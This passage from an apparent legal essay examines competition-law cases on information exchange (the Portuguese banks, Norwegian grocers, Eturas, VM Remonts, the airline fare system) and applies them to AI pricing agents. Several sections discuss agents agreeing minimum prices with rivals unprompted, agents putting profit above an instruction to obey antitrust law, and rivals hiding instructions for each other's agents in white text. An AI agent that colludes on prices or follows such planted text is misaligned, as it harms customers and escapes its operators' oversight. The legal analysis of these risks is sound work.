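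In September 2019 the Portuguese Competition Authority fined the banks a total of 225 million euros. It treated the standalone exchange of information as a restriction by object, without alleging that the banks had fixed prices or divided up customers. Unlike an American court applying the rule of reason, it therefore did not examine how the exchange had affected the cost of loans. Most of the banks appealed, arguing that exchanging information was not harmful enough in itself to justify skipping an analysis of its effects. The Portuguese competition court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, when an exchange can be a restriction by object.

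### Why the Court did not require proof of effects

The Court answered in July 2024. It reasoned that in a normal market each firm decides its own policy and remains unsure what its rivals will do next. An exchange that removes this uncertainty is a form of coordination, and it can restrict competition by object if the information is both confidential and strategic.

Information is confidential if firms in the market do not already know it. It is strategic if it could reveal, once combined with what is already known, how a rival intends to compete. Future credit spreads were strategic because banks compete on them. Macfarlanes' *The €225m question* explains that a planned change in spreads would reveal the rates a bank meant to offer customers before any individual negotiation. The Court called exchanges about future prices, or about some of the factors that determine them, "inherently anti-competitive".

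Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Standalone information exchange* lists several of the banks' failed arguments, including that the exchange of future information was sporadic and that a spread is only one part of the price of a loan. The Court accepted that benchmarking can be good for competition, but did not accept it as a defence for sharing confidential plans.

The Court also thought that the lending volumes could be strategic, although they described the past, because a bank might combine them with other data to work out what a rival was planning. This could matter a good deal for AI agents, which can probably work out more from such a total than a sales manager could. If courts take the recipient's abilities into account, whether a figure is strategic could depend on who receives it. Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* criticises the judgment for giving no clear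 criteria, since neither the age of the data nor its public availability is decisive.

### How the banks escaped the fines

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the facts to national courts. In September 2024 the Portuguese competition court found that the exchange had the object of distorting competition, and upheld the fines.

On 10 February 2025 the Lisbon Court of Appeal cancelled the banks' fines because the time limit for the case had expired. According to Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa's *Nota à imprensa* (2025), the exchange ended in March 2013 and the competition law of 2012 allowed at most ten and a half years. The deadline therefore passed on 1 September 2023, or on 11 February 2024 if the special COVID-19 rules applied. Both dates fall before the Court of Justice's ruling in the case. The lower court had thought that the referral to the Court of Justice paused the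 time limit, but the majority held that it did not. One of the three judges dissented.

That decision became final in August 2025, when the Constitutional Court refused to review it, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). The Portuguese parliament then passed a one-article law, which took effect on 18 August 2026. It applies the longer time limits of 2022 to pending cases, as Jornal Económico's *Lei para evitar prescrição de processos sobre concorrência pendentes em vigor* (2026) reports. The law came too late for the banks' case, and they paid nothing, but the Court of Justice's interpretation still binds national courts that face a similar question.

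### T-Mobile, Anic and the presumption of use

The banks exchanged data for more than ten years, while the flour agents in the earlier example wrote to each other only once. Under *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), a single exchange can be enough for an infringement.

Representatives of five Dutch mobile phone operators met in June 2001 and discussed cutting the standard payments that dealers received for signing up contract customers. The Court of Justice held that this could still be a concerted practice even though consumers did not pay these amounts and the authority relied on a single meeting. Firms may need regular contact to run a complicated cartel for years, but they may need only one conversation to coordinate a single change. The Court repeated in the banks' case that a single exchange of strategic information can be enough.

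In *Anic* (1999), a case about a cartel among makers of the plastic polypropylene, the Court explained that a concerted practice has three elements: contact between firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between them. An authority must prove the contact. If a firm then stays in the market, the Court presumes that it took account of what it learned, unless the firm proves otherwise. *T-Mobile* applied this presumption to a single meeting.

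The presumption makes sense for people. A sales manager who has heard a rival's price for next month cannot forget it when setting a price, and no outsider can check whether it influenced the decision.

### How one message can raise prices without a cartel

In a 2022 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, as the OECD summarises it, private sharing of prices can make customers pay more, under certain conditions, even if nobody monitors or retaliates. This applies to list prices and surcharges as well as final prices. When a firm discloses a price it intends to charge, it changes what its rival expects, even if the rival does not reply. The usual theory of collusion gives little reason to worry about a single message, because under that theory firms also need to catch and punish cheats.

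The two flour wholesalers can illustrate the idea with much simpler numbers than Harrington's. Each pays $16 for a sack of flour. At equal prices each sells 100 sacks a week, and every dollar of difference moves 25 sacks to the cheaper seller. If *p* is a wholesaler's own price and *r* is its rival's, its weekly profit is

(*p* − 16) × (100 + 25(*r* − *p*)).

This is highest when *p* = 10 + *r*/2. If the two choose prices at the same time without any contact, each charges $20 and earns $400.

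Now suppose wholesaler A tells B it will charge $22, and B believes it. B's most profitable price is then $21. B sells 125 sacks and earns $625, while A sells 75 sacks and earns $450. Both earn more than before, and every bakery pays at least a dollar more per sack. B made no promise and even undercut A, and A had no reason to punish B.

The result depends on A keeping to its price. If A could still change its price after B had settled on $21, A would do better at $20.50. B would expect this and trust A's message less. A message from software that can change a price in seconds is therefore less believable than one from a wholesaler that has already printed its price list. But agents that write to each other every month can build a record of keeping to the prices they announce, and some firms will have systems that fix prices in advance and prevent the agent from changing them.

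### The Norwegian price hunters

Exchanges of current prices are harder to condemn. The largest European case on them is Norwegian and concerns shelf prices that any shopper could see. Norway is outside the EU but applies an almost identical rule under the European Economic Area agreement.

Three grocery groups, Coop, Norgesgruppen and Rema 1000, have 95% of the Norwegian market. A research company sent them weekly reports on each other's prices until 2007, but stopped after the competition authority warned that this could be illegal. In 2010 the groups adopted a standard for comparative advertising, which let them visit each other's shops to check the claims in their advertisements. According to the Norwegian Competition Authority's *Coop, Norgesgruppen and Rema fined 4.9 billion NOK*, the groups agreed in 2011 that their visitors, known as price hunters, could use hand scanners to collect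 large numbers of prices, and in 2012 they widened the access again. Eventually they received updates on each other's prices several times a day.

A chain that cuts a price gains only until its rivals respond, like the cheating seller in the earlier model. Suppose a chain sells 1,000 frozen pizzas a day and makes 10 kroner on each. If it cuts the price by 2 kroner, it sells 2,000 a day until the others match it, and then 1,000 again. If it raises the price by 2 kroner, it sells 500 a day until the others follow, and then 1,000 again. The table shows the change in its profit over two weeks, in kroner.

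| | Rivals respond after 7 days | Rivals respond after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut | +28,000 | −26,000 |
| Price rise | −14,000 | +26,500 |

When information is slow, the chain gains by cutting the price and loses by raising it, and the reverse is true when information is fast. Fast information also reduces the loss from a failed price rise. If the rivals do not follow, the chain loses 1,000 kroner if it can reverse the rise after six hours, but 28,000 if it takes a week to find out. The authority found documents showing that the chains had used the price data to test whether competitors would join in price increases.

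In August 2024 the Norwegian Competition Authority fined Norgesgruppen 2.3 billion kroner and the other two grocery chains 1.3 billion each, a total of 4.9 billion kroner, or about 420 million euros. It had planned to treat the arrangement as a restriction by object and had estimated fines of 21 billion kroner. According to adeb.no's *The Norwegian Competition Authority fines Norway's three leading grocery chains*, it dropped this approach after losing *Bokbasen*, another case about the exchange of current prices. It then had to show harmful effects.

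The Competition Appeals Tribunal upheld the decision unanimously in August 2025. According to Thommessen's *Record fines against grocery chains upheld by the Competition Appeals Board*, the tribunal found that each chain's weaker incentive to cut prices was enough to put upward pressure on them, even without proof that the chains had coordinated prices.

All three chains appealed to the Gulating court of appeal in Bergen, where the hearing opened on 12 October 2026. According to Kausland and Litland (2026), in *Prisjegersaken starter i Gulating lagmannsrett i dag*, Norgesgruppen's lawyer argues that the chains agreed on access to the shops but not on what to do with the information, that the information was public anyway, and that the chains' margins fell during the period. Falling margins are some evidence of competition, but they do not show how far margins would have fallen without the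 scanners. Coop's lawyers say that the authorities are relying on theory, and several chains have submitted their own analyses.

The state's lawyer, Lisa-Mari Moen Jünge, accepts that a chain may watch its rivals' prices. *Matkjedenes prisjegere i retten* (Olaisen and Sandøy, 2026) reports that she objects to cooperation on an almost industrial scale. The chains still send people to shop at their rivals' stores, and each day a food bank receives 50 to 60 kilos of the groceries these shoppers buy.

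At the hearing, the court excluded the press and public while it heard some of the central evidence, because it contained trade secrets, but let representatives of all three chains stay under a duty of confidentiality. Magne Strandberg, a law professor, said in *Reagerer på hemmelighold i prisjegersaken* (Litland, 2026) that some of this may be information the chains ought to keep secret from each other. The court had set aside two months for the case, and there were no reports of a judgment by early December.

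### Why the Spanish tobacco case failed

The outcome of the Spanish cigarette case also depended on effects. In 2019 the competition authority found against Philip Morris, Altadis and JTI over the daily sales data they received through Logista, the dominant wholesaler. The National Audience, the court that reviews such decisions, annulled the finding in 2025 for three reasons, which the OECD sets out.

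The authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data, or connected the data to the harm. Some of the supposed effects continued where firms had lost access to the data, and they did not appear in other tobacco products that the same service covered. The authority dated the effects from 2008, although the exchange had begun in the late 1990s. The court also doubted that the data were strategic. It regarded daily deliveries by province as mainly logistical information and did not see how a manufacturer would use them to influence competition.

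The last reason is the weakest. If industry totals can help firms police a cartel, as in Awaya and Krishna's model, daily figures for each rival would help much more. But a model cannot explain why ten years of data had no visible effect before 2008. The Norwegian authority had an easier task because it could explain how the scanners changed the reward for cutting a price, and it had documents showing the chains using the data.

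### One message about next month's price

Suppose that one flour wholesaler's agent tells the other wholesaler's agent, once, that a sack will cost $22 from 1 January. The price is confidential because no customer has seen it, and strategic because it reveals how the sender plans to compete. After the Portuguese judgment, an authority would have a good case that the message restricts competition by object, at least if the two wholesalers supply most of the city. The authority would not need to study flour prices. Under *T-Mobile*, a single message can be enough, and the wholesalers could not defend this one as benchmarking.

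The authority would still have to show that the firms took part in a concerted practice, which depends partly on what each firm knew about the message and whether it distanced itself from the exchange. If the authority shows this, the court presumes that a recipient that stayed in business used the information, even if its price did not change. An agent that had planned to cut its price to $19, but kept it at $20 after reading the message, has also taken the message into account.

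### A continuous feed of current prices

If the agents never mention the future but send each other their current prices every minute, the arrangement is the same as the Norwegian grocers', except that nobody has to walk through shops to collect the prices. After *Bokbasen*, a Norwegian authority would probably try to prove anticompetitive effects. The mechanism is the same as for frozen pizza, with a shorter delay.

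The case may depend on how the agents get the prices. If each wholesaler publishes its prices on a website and the other's agent reads them without asking, the firms are not cooperating, however fast the agent reads. This is ordinary monitoring, and the result may be lawful tacit collusion. But if the two firms gave each other's agents a private connection, or blocked automated visitors from their websites but made an exception for each other, they would have agreed on access, as the grocers did when they allowed the scanners. An authority could then object, as in Norway, that rivals had become better informed while customers had not.

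A feed can also reveal future prices unintentionally. Suppose an agent decides on a new price at four in the afternoon and sends it to the feed at once, but the website doesn't update until midnight. For eight hours the rival knows a future price that is still confidential, much like a bank's planned change in spreads. An investigator could find this by comparing the times in the feed with those on the website. A firm could avoid it by waiting until the price is public before sending it.

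### Whether logs weaken the Anic presumption

Courts have applied the *Anic* presumption to firms in which people made the decisions. In principle, a firm that uses software agents has a better chance of rebutting it, because it can record what information each agent received, and no such record exists of a manager's thinking. A wholesaler with complete records may be able to show that a rival's message reached the agent that arranges deliveries and that nothing passed from there to the agent that sets prices.

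But if one agent both reads messages and sets prices, the logs may hurt the firm's case, because they would show that the agent had the rival's price among its inputs when it chose its own. The authority might then not need the presumption. It could rerun the decision without the message to see whether the price changes, as an expert could with the stock figures in the earlier example.

The firm could run the same test in its own defence. It would have to remove every trace of the message, including from any summary or notes the agent had saved. It would also have to test decisions to leave a price unchanged, or it would miss the cut to $19 that the agent never made. The model's written reasoning would be weaker evidence, since a language model can be influenced by something it does not mention.

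Suppose the firm reruns the decision 200 times with the message and 200 times without it, and the average price is $20.40 with the message and $20.30 without. The ten-cent gap might be chance. In an American case like the turkey litigation, the plaintiff has to show that the data were used, so an unclear result favours the firm. Under *Anic*, the firm has to prove that it did not use the information, so the same result favours the authority.

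The presumption is therefore easier to rebut for a firm that has kept rivals' messages away from its pricing system, and about as hard as before for every other firm. A firm that deletes its logs cannot use them to rebut the presumption. A firm that keeps every log might also be unable to do so if it rents its model and the supplier has since withdrawn that version, because the firm could no longer repeat the decision.

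## Eturas and when a firm answers for messages its agent sends or receives

Under the *Anic* presumption, a court assumes that a firm used what a rival told it, but only after the authority has shown that the firm took part in the exchange. Participation is fairly easy to show if two sales managers met for lunch, but harder if a message arrived in a mailbox that perhaps nobody opened, or if only software read it. The Court of Justice considered unopened messages in 2016 in *Eturas*, a case about Lithuanian travel agencies.

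### The cap on holiday discounts

Eturas licensed an online booking system to travel agencies, which used it to sell package holidays on their own websites. The agencies set their own prices, and nothing in the licence allowed Eturas to change them. Each agency also had a mailbox in the system that worked like email, so someone had to open a message to read it.

According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the director of Eturas sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote" on 25 August 2009, asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through the internal mailbox. The administrator wrote that from 2 pm that day the system would cut any discount above 3% to 3%, and that this would protect the agencies' commission and "normalise the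 conditions of competition". Eturas then changed the software to match. An agency could still give a customer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight agencies went on to advertise a 3% discount.

One agency reported the arrangement. In 2012 the Lithuanian Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. It imposed fines of 5 million litas (about 1.4 million euros) and granted the informant immunity. The Council reasoned that any agency using the system without objecting could assume all the others would apply the cap too.

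Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, because the system brought in only a tiny part of their turnover. Others had made no sales through it. The Council answered that a careful business cannot ignore messages about the tools it works with.

### What the Court required to show awareness

The Court of Justice held that the presumption of innocence prevents a court from inferring that an agency knew, or should have known, about the message just because Eturas had sent it. The authority has to prove an infringement. If there is other "objective and consistent" evidence, however, a court may presume that an agency knew of the message from the day Eturas sent it. The agency must then have a realistic chance to rebut this presumption, for example by proving that it never received the message, never looked at that part of the system, or did not look until later. National law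 determines how much evidence is enough.

The Court held that an agency that knew about the message and stayed silent could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice, because its silence amounted to tacit assent. If an agency didn't know about the message, the system's reducing its discounts was not enough to make it a participant without other evidence that it had assented.

The Lithuanian court then applied the ruling to each agency. It looked for admissions and other signs of knowledge, such as an agency reducing its discount after learning of the cap (Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania, *SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case*, 2016). It upheld the findings against agencies that knew about the cap and did not object. It lifted the fines on agencies that had opposed the cap and on those whose knowledge the Council had failed to prove.

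According to Lawrance and Linsner (2017), *Eturas* still leaves unclear what evidence would be enough without an admission. They advise businesses to monitor their online channels and warn that deliberately turning a blind eye might not protect a firm. The judgment still gives firms an incentive to do so, since the agencies that paid least attention were among those that escaped liability.

### How a firm can distance itself

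A firm that knows about a collusive message can avoid liability by public distancing, which means openly refusing to go along with it or reporting it to the authorities. The European Commission advises in its guidelines on cooperation between competitors that a firm at a meeting should object at once and, if the others carry on, leave in a way that makes the reason obvious. A private note of disapproval in the firm's own files is not enough, because distancing depends on how the other participants understood the firm's position.

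The travel agencies could not send an objection to everyone involved, because they did not know who else had received the message. The Court therefore held that a clear objection to the system's administrator could count instead.

It also accepted that an agency could rebut the presumption by systematically giving discounts above 3%. One such discount to a regular customer would presumably not be enough.

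The Commission also applies *Eturas* to unsolicited emails. A firm that receives a competitor's sensitive information can distance itself by replying clearly that it does not want the information.

### VM Remonts and a rented agent

*Eturas* leaves open whose knowledge counts as the firm's, but the law is settled for employees. A firm is liable for what an employee does on its behalf, even if no manager knew (Wathelet, 2015, *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015*). The Court reasoned that people rarely attend cartel meetings with formal instructions to break the law. Wathelet was advising the Court on *VM Remonts*, a Latvian case about an outside contractor.

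The city of Jūrmala invited bids to supply food to schools. One bidder, Pārtikas kompānija, set its prices independently and sent its draft bid to a legal adviser, which passed the work to a subcontractor, MMD lietas. Without telling Pārtikas, MMD lietas had also agreed to prepare bids for two rivals. An MMD lietas employee used the Pārtikas draft as a template, pricing one rival's bid about 5% below it and the other's about 5% below that. The competition authority fined all three companies, although the scheme had left Pārtikas with the highest bid.

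In July 2016 the Court held that an independent contractor is a separate business whose acts do not automatically count as its client's. The client is liable only if one of three conditions holds:

- the contractor was in fact acting under the client's direction or control;
- the client knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them by its own conduct; or
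- the client could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts of its competitors and the contractor, and was prepared to accept the risk.

The Court added that the second condition is not met when a contractor uses a client's confidential information to complete competitors' bids without telling the client.

A flour wholesaler might rent its pricing agent from a software company. If the wholesaler writes the agent's instructions, connects it to the price list and can switch it off, the agent is probably under the wholesaler's direction or control. In its guidelines, the Commission similarly compares an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a firm's "direction or control", and concludes that the algorithm remains under the firm's control. A firm involved in illegal pricing therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set the prices.

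The guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and that statement concerns firms already involved in an illegal practice. It does not address when a message between two agents makes their firms participants in one. The wholesaler's control is also less clear if the software company runs the agent as a managed service, writes its instructions and works for several competing wholesalers, much as MMD lietas did.

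A manager would meet the condition about knowledge and intention if they read in a weekly report that the agent has settled on a minimum price with a rival's agent, and leave it running to keep the higher margin. This holds even if the manager did not suggest the idea.

Foreseeability is the most open-ended condition. It might be met if the supplier's manual warned that the agent sometimes proposes price deals, and the wholesaler still let it communicate freely with competitors. Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, argues that the Court should not have included this condition. The Court took the wording from *Anic*, where the firm had attended cartel meetings and could judge from them what the others might do. A client that attended no such meetings has no such basis, so a duty to foresee its contractor's collusion would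 rest on speculation.

This objection is less persuasive for software. Before using an agent, a firm can run it through a thousand simulated weeks of flour sales and see whether it offers deals to rivals, which the firm cannot do with a consultant. If the agent does offer them, the firm has good reason to expect the same in the market. The objection still has some force for a small bakery supplier that buys a ready-made agent and cannot test it.

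### Hydrolevel and apparent authority

American courts can hold a firm liable for the acts of people it neither employs nor closely controls. The leading antitrust authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit body with more than 90,000 members, publishes safety codes that most states have written into law. In the 1960s McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel entered the market with a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell customer.

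A McDonnell vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant code. The vice president and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the reply, which in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME's stationery. McDonnell's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

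The Court held ASME liable for damages because the volunteers had acted with apparent authority, meaning that ASME's own conduct had led outsiders to believe they spoke for it. ASME argued that it should pay only if it had approved their actions. The Court rejected this because ASME could then escape liability "by ensuring that it remained ignorant" of what its agents did, and would have a reason to supervise them as little as possible. Nor did the agents need to have meant to benefit ASME. Only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and the prospect of damages would encourage it to do so.

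A wholesaler whose agent carries a signed A2A card is telling other businesses that the agent speaks for it. Under the reasoning in *Hydrolevel*, the wholesaler would have difficulty arguing later that nobody had approved a particular message. But the agents in *Hydrolevel* were people. A court unwilling to extend agency law to software could treat the program as a tool, like a fax machine, and its messages as the wholesaler's own.

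Both approaches still require an agreement. *Hydrolevel* determines who is liable for an antitrust violation, not whether one occurred. US law therefore makes it easier to hold a firm responsible for an outside agent than *VM Remonts* does, but it requires proof of more than a concerted practice.

### The poster sellers and criminal intent

This is straightforward when people make the agreement and software carries it out. The British poster sellers Trod and GB eye agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK website unless a third seller was cheaper. The exception made sense because keeping their prices up would then mostly have sent customers to the cheaper seller. Each company then set up its own repricing software to follow the rule, according to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames*.

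The CMA dated the arrangement from March 2011 to July 2015. GB eye reported it and received immunity, while Trod paid a fine reduced by 20% for cooperating. The CMA later secured a company director's disqualification.

In the American case, David Topkins faced a criminal charge of fixing poster prices on Amazon between September 2013 and January 2014. Fox Business' *U.S. Announces First Antitrust E-Commerce Prosecution* reports that he was accused of writing the code for the algorithms that coordinated the price changes. Such code can help prosecutors, because an instruction never to undercut a named rival is hard to explain innocently.

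A criminal conviction also requires intent. In *Gypsum*, the plasterboard case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant's knowledge of the probable anticompetitive consequences is enough if those consequences followed. In price-fixing cases, appeals courts have generally asked whether the defendant knowingly joined the conspiracy. Topkins agreed to plead guilty, so the prosecutors did not have to prove intent.

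Courts attribute to a company the intent of the people who act for it, even when those people disobey instructions. In *Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel purchasing agent threatened to take business away from a supplier, against managers' instructions, and a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction. By analogy, telling an AI agent to obey antitrust law would not necessarily protect a firm. But the purchasing agent was a person, capable of intent. If no human at a firm knows that its software is fixing prices, prosecutors have no one's intent to attribute to the company, unless courts are willing to find intent in the software.

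### When nobody told the agent to collude

Suppose two firms tell their agents only to maximise profit, and the agents settle on a minimum price between themselves. Antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp wrote in 2026 that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do.

This position has the advantage of being consistent with the law on tacit collusion. Hovenkamp quotes the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who predicted in 1941 that firms that learn from experience would "sooner or later" behave as if they had combined. If courts punished firms because their software had learned to do this, they would have to explain why managers who learn to do it themselves go unpunished.

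A reader pointed out that agents can also talk to each other and asked whether the law could apply to them. Hovenkamp replied that if collusion through these exchanges is foreseeable, the human operator has a duty to prevent it and could be liable for failing to. He left open whether the per se rule would apply.

That would cover many realistic cases, but such a duty is hard to find in Section 1. An operator who carelessly lets an agent collude has been negligent, but negligence is not an agreement. A court could perhaps reason that a firm that gives software the power to make deals has authorised the deals the software makes. The human choice would then be the decision to deploy the agent, which is quite different from agreeing on a price.

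Italy's government proposed an openly negligence-based rule in *VM Remonts*. It argued that Pārtikas had been careless in hiring a contractor without forbidding it to work for competitors or to reuse the bid. A firm in that position would be liable unless it proved that it could not reasonably have foreseen and prevented the misconduct. One strong argument for applying this rule to AI agents is that it puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence. The firm chooses the agent, writes its instructions and holds its logs, while customers and authorities see only the prices.

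Wathelet also proposed shifting the burden to the client, but the Court declined. This is consistent with *Eturas*, where it refused to presume knowledge merely because a message had been sent. Hindsight is also a danger, since almost any collusion looks foreseeable once an investigator has found it. EU law can punish negligent infringements, but Wathelet noted that a firm must still have taken part in the concerted practice deliberately. On this view, a firm may negligently fail to see that its conduct would harm competition, but negligence does not make it a participant.

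The Commission argued in the same case for a narrower rule. A firm would be liable if the misconduct fell within the tasks it had given the contractor, or if it knew of the misconduct and did not distance itself from it. Applied to software, this rule would cover a pricing agent that made a deal on prices, but probably not a delivery agent that did the same. The Court did not adopt this test either, although firms would find it easier to apply than foreseeability.

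Others, including the congressional antitrust counsel Adam Cella, see a gap in the law. *Agentic AI*, a commentary by Prompers, Ford and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters, notes that authorities have acknowledged that opaque algorithms can make it difficult to attribute conduct to a particular firm. The argument for leaving the gap for legislators to fill is that competition fines are severe, and businesses should know in advance how to avoid them. If no person promised anything or knew about the messages, a court that found an agreement would be changing the law after the event.

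The obvious reply is that employers are already liable for cartels they knew nothing about, and that an exemption for software would reward firms that replaced their sales managers with it. It is also becoming harder for a firm to claim that its agent's collusion came as a surprise. Prompers and colleagues warn that agents may put profit ahead of an instruction to obey antitrust law, and describe a discussion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which agents argued for forming cartels. Good supervision may help a company show that it could not have foreseen or stopped the collusion, but many authorities, including the Commission and the CMA, would not reduce its fine for that reason.

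The gap is probably small in the EU for an agent that its firm configures and controls. It is larger in the United States, at least until a court decides whether two programs can make an agreement on behalf of firms that don't know about it. It is larger still for criminal charges.

### An unsolicited proposal that no employee sees

Suppose wholesaler A's agent tells wholesaler B's agent that A will raise its price from $20 to $22 a sack on Monday and suggests that B do the same. B's agent, which also sets B's prices, reads the message and does not reply. No employee at B sees it. On Monday both wholesalers start charging $22.

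Under EU law, B could not claim that the message was never opened, because its logs record exactly when the agent read it. It is harder to say whether B was aware of the message. If a court treats the agent like an employee, B was aware. If the court requires that a person knew, the authority needs more evidence, and B's matching price would be weaker evidence than the discount cuts were in Lithuania. When a travel agency there cut its discount soon after the message, someone at the agency had probably read it, whereas B's price rise suggests only that its software used the message. Investigators would have to look for an alert on a manager's phone, a summary that mentioned A's proposal, or an employee who approved the new price.

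The employee comparison seems to fit better, because B gave a single agent the power to receive messages and set prices. If what the agent received did not count as known to B, any firm could avoid awareness by having no humans read its mail. But *Eturas* makes the outcome uncertain, because the Court would not treat a duty to read messages as proof that someone had read them.

If B was aware, its silence is a problem. B's agent could have replied that B did not want such information, and it can be technically set up to do so. As A was the only other participant, the refusal should have gone to A. But if only A's agent read it, B might struggle to prove what A understood, so it would be safer to send a copy to a person at A or report the message to the competition authority. A refusal would also be less convincing if B then raised its price to $22 on the day A had proposed.

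Suppose an employee finds the message in the logs three weeks later. *Eturas* allows B to argue that it didn't know about the message before then. But B clearly knows from that day on, and leaving the price at $22 without objecting would look like assent. B should object to the message or report it, and have someone set the price again without using A's proposal.

A plaintiff under US law would start from a weaker position, because an unanswered proposal is not an agreement. The plaintiff would have to argue that B accepted the proposal by raising its price. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court held that film distributors could join a conspiracy by acting on an invitation that each knew the others had received, even if they made no promises to each other. B might answer that it was only following A's price, which is lawful. The timing weakens that defence, since B raised its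 price on the same day as A, before it could have seen A's new price in the market. Higher wheat costs would be a better explanation for the increase, if the agent's records supported it.

If B never joined the conspiracy, it does not have to send a refusal, although a refusal would be useful evidence. If its agent had replied "agreed", B would be in a much worse position. *Hydrolevel* would make it difficult for B to rely on its managers' ignorance, and the dispute would be about whether software can make the commitment that Section 1 requires. Under *Gypsum*, a firm that wants to withdraw from a conspiracy must act against the conspiracy's aims and tell the other members in a way likely to reach them.

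A criminal case against B would probably fail because nobody there knew about the proposal. A's employees would be at greater risk if they had told their agent to send it, but Section 1 does not punish a failed attempt to reach an agreement. The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under a separate statute, even if nobody accepts.

A could also try to hide its proposal. Prompers and colleagues describe rivals placing instructions for each other's agents in white text on a white background, which software can read but people cannot see. An employee at B who checked A's website would see an ordinary price list, so it would be harder to prove that anyone at B knew about the proposal. But the hidden text would be strong evidence against A, because a firm has no reason to hide a price announcement meant for customers. If B's website contained similar text addressed to A's agent, B could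 hardly claim to be a passive recipient.

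## The airline fare system and signalling through public prices

The US government alleged that from 1988 eight American airlines negotiated fare rises through a shared computer system whose fares travel agents could also look up. White-on-white text on a public website is a comparable channel, open to anyone but usually read only by software.

### How airlines proposed a fare rise

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the airlines owned, collected fares from nearly every domestic carrier. At least once every working day the airlines sent ATP their changes, and ATP passed them on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al., Proposed Final Judgment* (1994), an airline could attach these details to a fare:

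- a first ticket date, when the fare was supposed to go on sale;
- a last ticket date, when it was supposed to end; and
- a footnote code, such as "A" or "32", which identified the note containing the dates.

The airlines did not have to keep to either date. A fare rise typically went through these steps:

1. One airline filed higher fares on certain routes with a first ticket date in the future. Passengers could not buy them yet, so the airline lost no sales. It often put the same footnote code on all the fares to show that they belonged together.
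2. A rival that agreed filed the same increases on the same routes for the same date. A rival that wanted something else filed a counterproposal.
3. If some airlines held out, the others postponed the date, sometimes for weeks. They could also file cheap fares on routes that mattered to a holdout and offer to remove them if it gave in.
4. Once all the significant airlines had filed the same increase for the same date, their fares went up together.

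A Continental employee wrote that new fares could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. The government said it had identified more than fifty agreements, affecting hundreds of routes. Its economic expert looked at 29 of the 400 markets that one agreement covered and estimated that passengers there had paid at least $11 million extra.

Airlines also used the system to get rid of discounts. In April 1989 American offered a discount on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta had many empty seats on that route, so it put the discount on all its flights. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It filed a second version of the discount that was limited to two flights and would start later. American also filed discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same prices, footnote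 code and last ticket date as its Chicago fares.

A Delta pricing employee recognised the Atlanta fares as "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its Chicago discount and filed one limited to two flights. American then removed its Atlanta discounts before their last ticket date, which the government took as evidence that the date had been a message to Delta. Many travellers paid up to $138 more for a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

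### What the decree banned

The government sued in December 1992, alleging that the airlines had fixed prices, which is illegal per se. It also alleged, under the rule of reason, that running the system this way made coordination unnecessarily easy, even when the airlines reached no specific agreement. United and USAir settled at once, and the other six airlines and ATP followed in March 1994. American continued to deny the allegations, and no court decided whether the filings amounted to agreements.

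The decree ran for ten years and banned first ticket dates completely. Airlines could use last ticket dates only in narrow circumstances, such as for a sale they advertised to the public or to match another airline's sale. They could not attach empty or duplicate footnotes, or put messages in their fare codes, such as letters that identified a rival. ATP could not show fare changes to airlines before sending those changes to the reservation systems.

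One traveller, Michael London of Texas, objected that advance notice of cheap fares had helped him plan trips. The Department of Justice replied in *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al.; Public Comments* (1994) that such fares changed constantly during negotiations and often never went on sale. The government had calculated that ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time. Airlines could still offer tickets in summer for winter travel, as long as passengers could buy them immediately.

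According to the same reply, the government had not brought criminal charges because regulators had once required airlines to file fares in advance. That history would have made it harder to prove that the airlines intended to fix prices. A firm whose agent inherits an old data format might make a similar argument about intent.

### Why real fares stayed lawful

Before settling, American asked about fare increases that took effect immediately. In one of its examples, airline A raises fares by 10% on a Friday, and passengers can buy at the new price from five that afternoon. On Saturday, airline B raises its fares by 5%. Both airlines then withdraw their increases. The next Friday, A raises its fares by 5%, B matches the increase on Saturday, and both keep the new fares.

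The Department of Justice answered that the decree allowed this, even as a regular pattern, and that it did not at present intend to challenge it under antitrust law either. It also accepted retaliation across routes, in which an airline answers a rival's $101 fare on one of its important routes with $101 fares on the rival's important routes. It acknowledged that such fares might communicate something, but passengers could buy them, and an airline that raised its fares risked losing sales for at least 24 hours.

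The two airlines in this example reach the same kind of result as airlines that used first ticket dates, and in much the same order. But here an airline loses money on each proposal the other doesn't follow, which makes bargaining slower and riskier. A court that banned this bargaining would have to tell airlines when they may change the prices they actually charge.

### When following a rival becomes an agreement

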